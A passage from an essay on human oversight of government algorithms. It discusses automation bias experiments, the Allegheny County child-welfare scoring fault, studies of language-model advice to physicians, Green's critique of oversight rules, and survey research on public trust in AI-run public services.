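| System's error rate | Wrong recommendations | Mistakes she corrects | Right recommendations she spoils | Wrong decisions at the end |
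|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 8% | 80 | 48 | 46 | 78 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

Her skill is the same in every row, and she is twelve times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Yet she cuts the worst system's mistakes by two-fifths and nearly triples the best system's mistakes. To avoid adding mistakes overall in the last row, she would have to override no more than about 1.2 per cent of the right recommendations.

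She also has little reason to check carefully. If she spends fifteen minutes on each file, she will read for an average of twelve and a half hours before she reaches a mistake by the best system. Under Athey and colleagues' model, in which officials make less effort as the AI improves, she would stop reading closely.

Part of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output against other evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, as when a caseworker cuts Anna Berg's rent supplement to 120 euros although the file contains her brother's new lease, or an error of omission, as when the caseworker fails to ask about undeclared income because the system didn't flag it. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore a system's good advice once they have seen it make a mistake.

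### Advice that fits what people already think

In the early 2020s, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments on automation bias in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people gave the same result.

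That is good evidence that people are no more likely to follow advice because it is labelled as an algorithm's, but weaker evidence that they reject wrong advice. The comparison would have found no automation bias even if 40 per cent of participants had followed a wrong prediction, as long as the share was the same whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern would undermine human review where it matters most, because reviewers would let through a biased system's mistakes about the minority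 while correcting those about the majority.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but officials may also differ from other people in more lasting ways, or may be more careful in a survey than at work. A single experiment, run at one time, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

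Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found a related pattern in *‘Just like I thought’*, where they gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not change their trust in the recommendations. Officers who behave like this will reject some bad advice, but they will also reject good advice that contradicts a prejudice. For example, a caseworker who believes that divorced brothers never move out will accept the recommendation to count Anna's brother and will be the least likely to accept a recommendation to leave him out.

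All of these experiments ask people to concentrate on a few invented cases, so they cannot show how someone would decide after thousands of cases. Much of the older evidence for automation bias comes from cockpits and hospitals, where people watch a reliable system for long periods. Time pressure and complex tasks make the bias worse.

### A fault in Allegheny County

A software fault once showed false risk scores to staff who were deciding which children might be in danger, something no ethics committee would let researchers do. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 reports to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff who answer these calls decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that condenses welfare, health and criminal justice records into a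 score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory.

In this period, call workers in Allegheny could drop a high-scoring report if a supervisor approved, and staff dropped about a third of them. The rule was weaker than the label "mandatory" implies, and Xu's description of these reports as going forward automatically leaves out this exception.

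The fault turned some of the program's inputs into zeros, so it displayed scores that were too low or too high. The researchers later calculated what each score should have been and compared the staff's decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

Staff had taken some account of the program. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it arrived, but among calls whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

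Staff were good at noticing when the program's score understated the danger. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of the calls that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. For calls whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, staff were about as likely to investigate when the screen showed a much lower score as when it showed the correct one. The visits that followed supported their judgement, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores of 11 to 15 were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

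Staff did less well with false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. Some of the wrongly marked families would have been investigated anyway, because many of these calls deserved a fairly high score. But a gap of nine percentage points is a modest correction, and outside the highest scores staff showed no clear sign of discounting exaggerated ones. The study is strong evidence that human review protects against errors of omission, but much weaker evidence that it protects against errors of commission, the kind that Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software produced.

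The researchers counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from the one the program should have calculated, which is itself only a prediction. The incorrect inputs were facts, such as a family's earlier contact with the county, that staff could look up in the original records. If the program had given too much weight to a correct fact, staff could not have found that error in the file.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions, but after talking to the county's staff they named several that probably helped. Call workers heard the caller themselves and had the time and access to open the original records. They had learned to screen calls before the program existed, and they had the power to disagree with it. The program also showed them a score without reasons. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might equally have persuaded staff that they didn't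 need to open the records.

### Advice from language models

A language model produces long, fluent explanations, so an official who uses one has more to check and might be more easily persuaded. Experiments with officials are still rare. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance in the United States, describes a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, but only when the chatbots were accurate. Looking up which documents a rule requires is a much narrower task than deciding a claim, and an agency has to worry about whether its chatbot is accurate.

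More detailed evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64 per cent of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35 per cent of the time.

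The physicians trusted the model far more when its answer came with a supporting citation. They accepted 77 per cent of its corrections, up from 34 per cent without one, but resisted only 35 per cent of its mistakes, down from 92 per cent. Whether citations improve decisions therefore depends on how accurate the model is. The table applies these rates to physicians who are right 70.8 per cent of the time on their own. It assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the model's and that they change an answer only when the model disagrees.

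| Model's accuracy | Physicians' final accuracy without citations | Physicians' final accuracy with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 66% |
| 76% | 77% | 77% |
| 90% | 79% | 86% |

With the weakest model, citations leave the physicians worse off than if they had received no advice. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of citations, because the study sorted the model's answers by whether they had one, and the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways. Even so, before an agency asks its supplier to add sources to every recommendation, it should find out whether its officials will check them.

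True statements can also mislead if the model stresses the wrong ones. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that participants' accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent after they read a model's analysis, but all but one of the models also led a notable number of people to change a right answer to a wrong one. In their written reasons, some participants had fixed on a detail that the analysis emphasised, while others feared overlooking a bad outcome that it described vividly. An analysis of Anna's claim could list only true facts about her brother's registration but dwell on how people hide a second income, making the caseworker reluctant to award the full amount.

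How far these findings apply to a benefits office is uncertain. Physicians have long training, and researchers can check their answers against a known solution. The question of whether Anna's brother belongs to her household has no known answer until a court or the legislature settles it, so the caseworker could not easily tell when the model had misled her, and neither could a researcher. For benefit advances, Britain's welfare department avoids part of the problem by not showing staff the model's rating, but an agency can't hide the output of a system whose purpose is to draft the decision.

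### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and similar documents that deal with human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them rest on an ability that most research suggests people lack:

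1. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.
2. When people do override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have been harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.
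3. The usual remedies, such as explanations, training and instructions to verify the output, have not reliably solved this.
4. A rule that requires human oversight therefore does little to prevent harm, but it reassures legislators and the public that a flawed system is safe to use.
5. It also moves the blame from the managers who bought the system to the officials who sign its decisions.

Green's best illustration is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so courts have no reason to use scores that are only allowed to support sentences judges would have passed anyway.

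This shows that the court was inconsistent, but not that a judge who is influenced by a score can no longer check it. Allegheny's call workers were influenced by the program, changing which families they investigated after it arrived, but they still overrode many of its mistakes. Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception to most of the evidence.

Defenders of human oversight can build on that exception by arguing that the result depends on whether officials have the time, information and power to disagree. Power alone is not enough, since American judges have plenty of it. Judges may also have a motive unrelated to accuracy, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime will face more criticism than one who detains someone harmless. But time and information are useless without power. An assessor who uses Australia's aged-care tool may have an hour with the person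 and see clearly what the tool has missed, and still be unable to change the result. The officials who examined high-risk childcare claims for the Dutch tax authority lacked information, because they did not know why the model had picked those claims.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide without human review. He wants an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Allegheny could have offered such evidence for missed dangers, but would have struggled to do so for false alarms.

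Any benefits agency could produce the same evidence cheaply by planting mistakes. It could take 100 closed files for which it knows the right answer, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them into the caseworkers' ordinary queue. A safeguard would stop any letters from going out. If the caseworkers corrected 60 of the files, the agency could be fairly confident that they catch between 50 and 70 per cent of mistakes of that kind. To find out how often they change a right recommendation to a wrong one, it would need a larger set of files with right recommendations. Since caseworkers would not know which files were tests, the result would also reflect their workload and boredom, which a laboratory experiment leaves out.

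Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test than his claim that oversight fails. It implies that governments would have rejected some of these systems if they could not have promised a human check, but his documents show only that they made the promise. New Zealand and Australia have since passed laws that let computers make welfare decisions without an official, so those governments did not need to promise a human check. The argument fits Canada's directive better. The directive allows high-impact systems if a person makes the final decision, but it does not ask departments to show that this person can catch mistakes.

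### Faster service and the sense of control

A minister might give a system more authority because it performs well, even as the people it serves withdraw their consent. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how much good performance increases public support. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read about tax administration, welfare applications and bail decisions in random order, with one of five descriptions randomly assigned for each subject.

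One described officials doing the work by hand. Another described an AI system that did it faster, more cheaply and more consistently. The other three repeated this favourable account and added a problem:

- dependency, in which the agency has dismissed so many staff that it can no longer correct the AI or go back,
- contestability, in which people can hardly challenge the AI's decisions,
- assessability, in which nobody knows how the AI decides.

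After each description, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they trusted the government and how much they felt that control was slipping away, for example because "anonymous forces" made decisions about their lives.

| Description | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
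| AI with benefits, hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, impossible to understand | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable description raised trust by half a point, but trust stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4. It also raised the sense of lost control by about a third of a point. People can evidently trust a government more while feeling that they have less say in what it does. Each of the added problems wiped out the gain in trust and made the sense of lost control much stronger. Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

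Wuttke and colleagues use these results to support an argument they call "failure by success". They treat the public as the ultimate principal, on whose behalf the government delegates work to AI. They argue that early uses save money and please people, so the government extends them and lets its own expertise shrink. The delegation then becomes hard to reverse, and the decisions become hard to understand or challenge. Once people notice, they lose trust in both the government and the AI. On this account, the early success causes the later failure because a system that performed badly from the start would not have spread so far.

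A smaller test with 301 other participants offers some support for the idea that people anticipate this. The dependency description made them agree 1.57 points more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI. But the purely favourable description also raised agreement, by 0.81 points, although it mentioned neither dismissals nor dependence.

### What the five descriptions compare

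The rise in trust may have little to do with AI. The description of officials lists only their faults. In the welfare version, they take four to six weeks, sometimes lose track of documents and decide similar cases differently. In the AI version, decisions come within days, often within 24 hours. Participants therefore compared a slow government with a fast one. They might have been just as pleased if the government had hired enough officials to answer within days, but the experiment did not test this.

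The description of officials also has no paragraph of problems to match the one added to the AI description. It could have described officials who leave objections unanswered for years or give no reasons for a refusal, as happened to Dutch parents. Comparing the two AI descriptions that differ only in the added paragraph is a fairer way to measure the effect of dependency. The sense of lost control then rises from 4.50 to 5.43, which is still a large effect.

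Even this comparison is almost circular. The dependency text describes an agency that is already "at the mercy of the AI system" and cannot find the cause of its own errors, rather than one that merely risks this. Participants who then report that government is losing control are repeating what they read. One text also shares wording with the question, since the tax version of the contestability problem has an "anonymous machine" making the decisions. The shared wording can't explain the whole result, because the other texts had effects just as large without it. But any long paragraph of bad news about a public service might lower trust. To rule that out, the experiment would have needed a text about an unrelated failure, such as a leak of personal data.

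Participants' wishes for more or less AI are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Those who read the favourable AI description were less likely than those who read about officials to want more AI. They may have been wary of AI, or they may have thought that a state in which AI handles every application already uses enough of it.

### Welfare, tax and the people who claim

Wuttke and colleagues call their findings robust across all three subjects, which is slightly too strong for welfare. The favourable description raised trust by 0.67 points for welfare, more than for tax (0.41) or bail (0.38). But its effect on the sense of lost control was only 0.23 points for welfare and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), compared with 0.35 for tax and 0.43 for bail. People who read the dependency description trusted the government less than those who read about officials, by 0.24 points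 for welfare, which also just missed significance, and 0.55 for tax. Compared with the favourable AI description, the dependency paragraph lowered trust by similar amounts, 0.91 points for welfare and 0.96 for tax. The differences between subjects are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, the most likely reason is that the welfare text emphasises people in hardship who wait weeks for money, which makes a faster system more attractive.

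Few participants in a general survey depend on welfare benefits. In a 2025 study of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan compared the views of people who claimed benefits with those of people who didn't. They asked participants to choose between human officials and an AI that would decide welfare claims faster but less accurately. The public overall accepted a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed, but claimants were less willing to accept the AI. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly.

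Both experiments found some support for automation when it makes decisions faster. Dong and colleagues also found that the people who pay for a benefit and the people who live on it disagree, which an average conceals. A ministry could find majority support for a system that most of its users would reject, and it could not rely on other citizens to represent those users' views.

Claimants may also be dissatisfied with the current system. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), people with experience of American food assistance complained that they could not check how the office had calculated their benefit and that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently. Some hoped that language models would make interpretations more consistent, partly by helping to train caseworkers. This fits the reluctance that Dong and colleagues found, because people can want clearer and more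 consistent decisions without wanting to accept more mistakes in exchange for speed. However, this evidence comes from interviews about what people expected from a system they had not yet dealt with.

### Testing "failure by success" over time

"Failure by success" is a claim about a sequence of events, but the survey compared different people's reactions to different texts within a few minutes. Texts about problems stood in for what the public might learn in later years. Wuttke and colleagues accept that reactions to hypothetical descriptions may not predict reactions to a real service, and that their online panel was not a random sample of the population.

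Whether the public would become aware of a hidden dependency is especially uncertain. Participants learned of the problem because the researchers told them. If Niu is right that a smoothly running administration absorbs its failures internally, most citizens might never be told. Those who do find out are more likely to learn from a wrong debt notice or a refused claim than from a general account of lost expertise. People could also feel less loss of control as they get used to tax letters that no official has seen.

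To test the argument, researchers would have to survey the same people before a service changed and for several years afterwards, in places that automated at different times. Indiana's staggered rollout would have suited such a study. The survey would need to sample claimants separately and ask what had happened to them, since someone whose renewal took a day will have learned different things about the system than someone who lost her benefit over a missing form. It would also have to follow claimants who dropped out, because a survey of current recipients would miss them.
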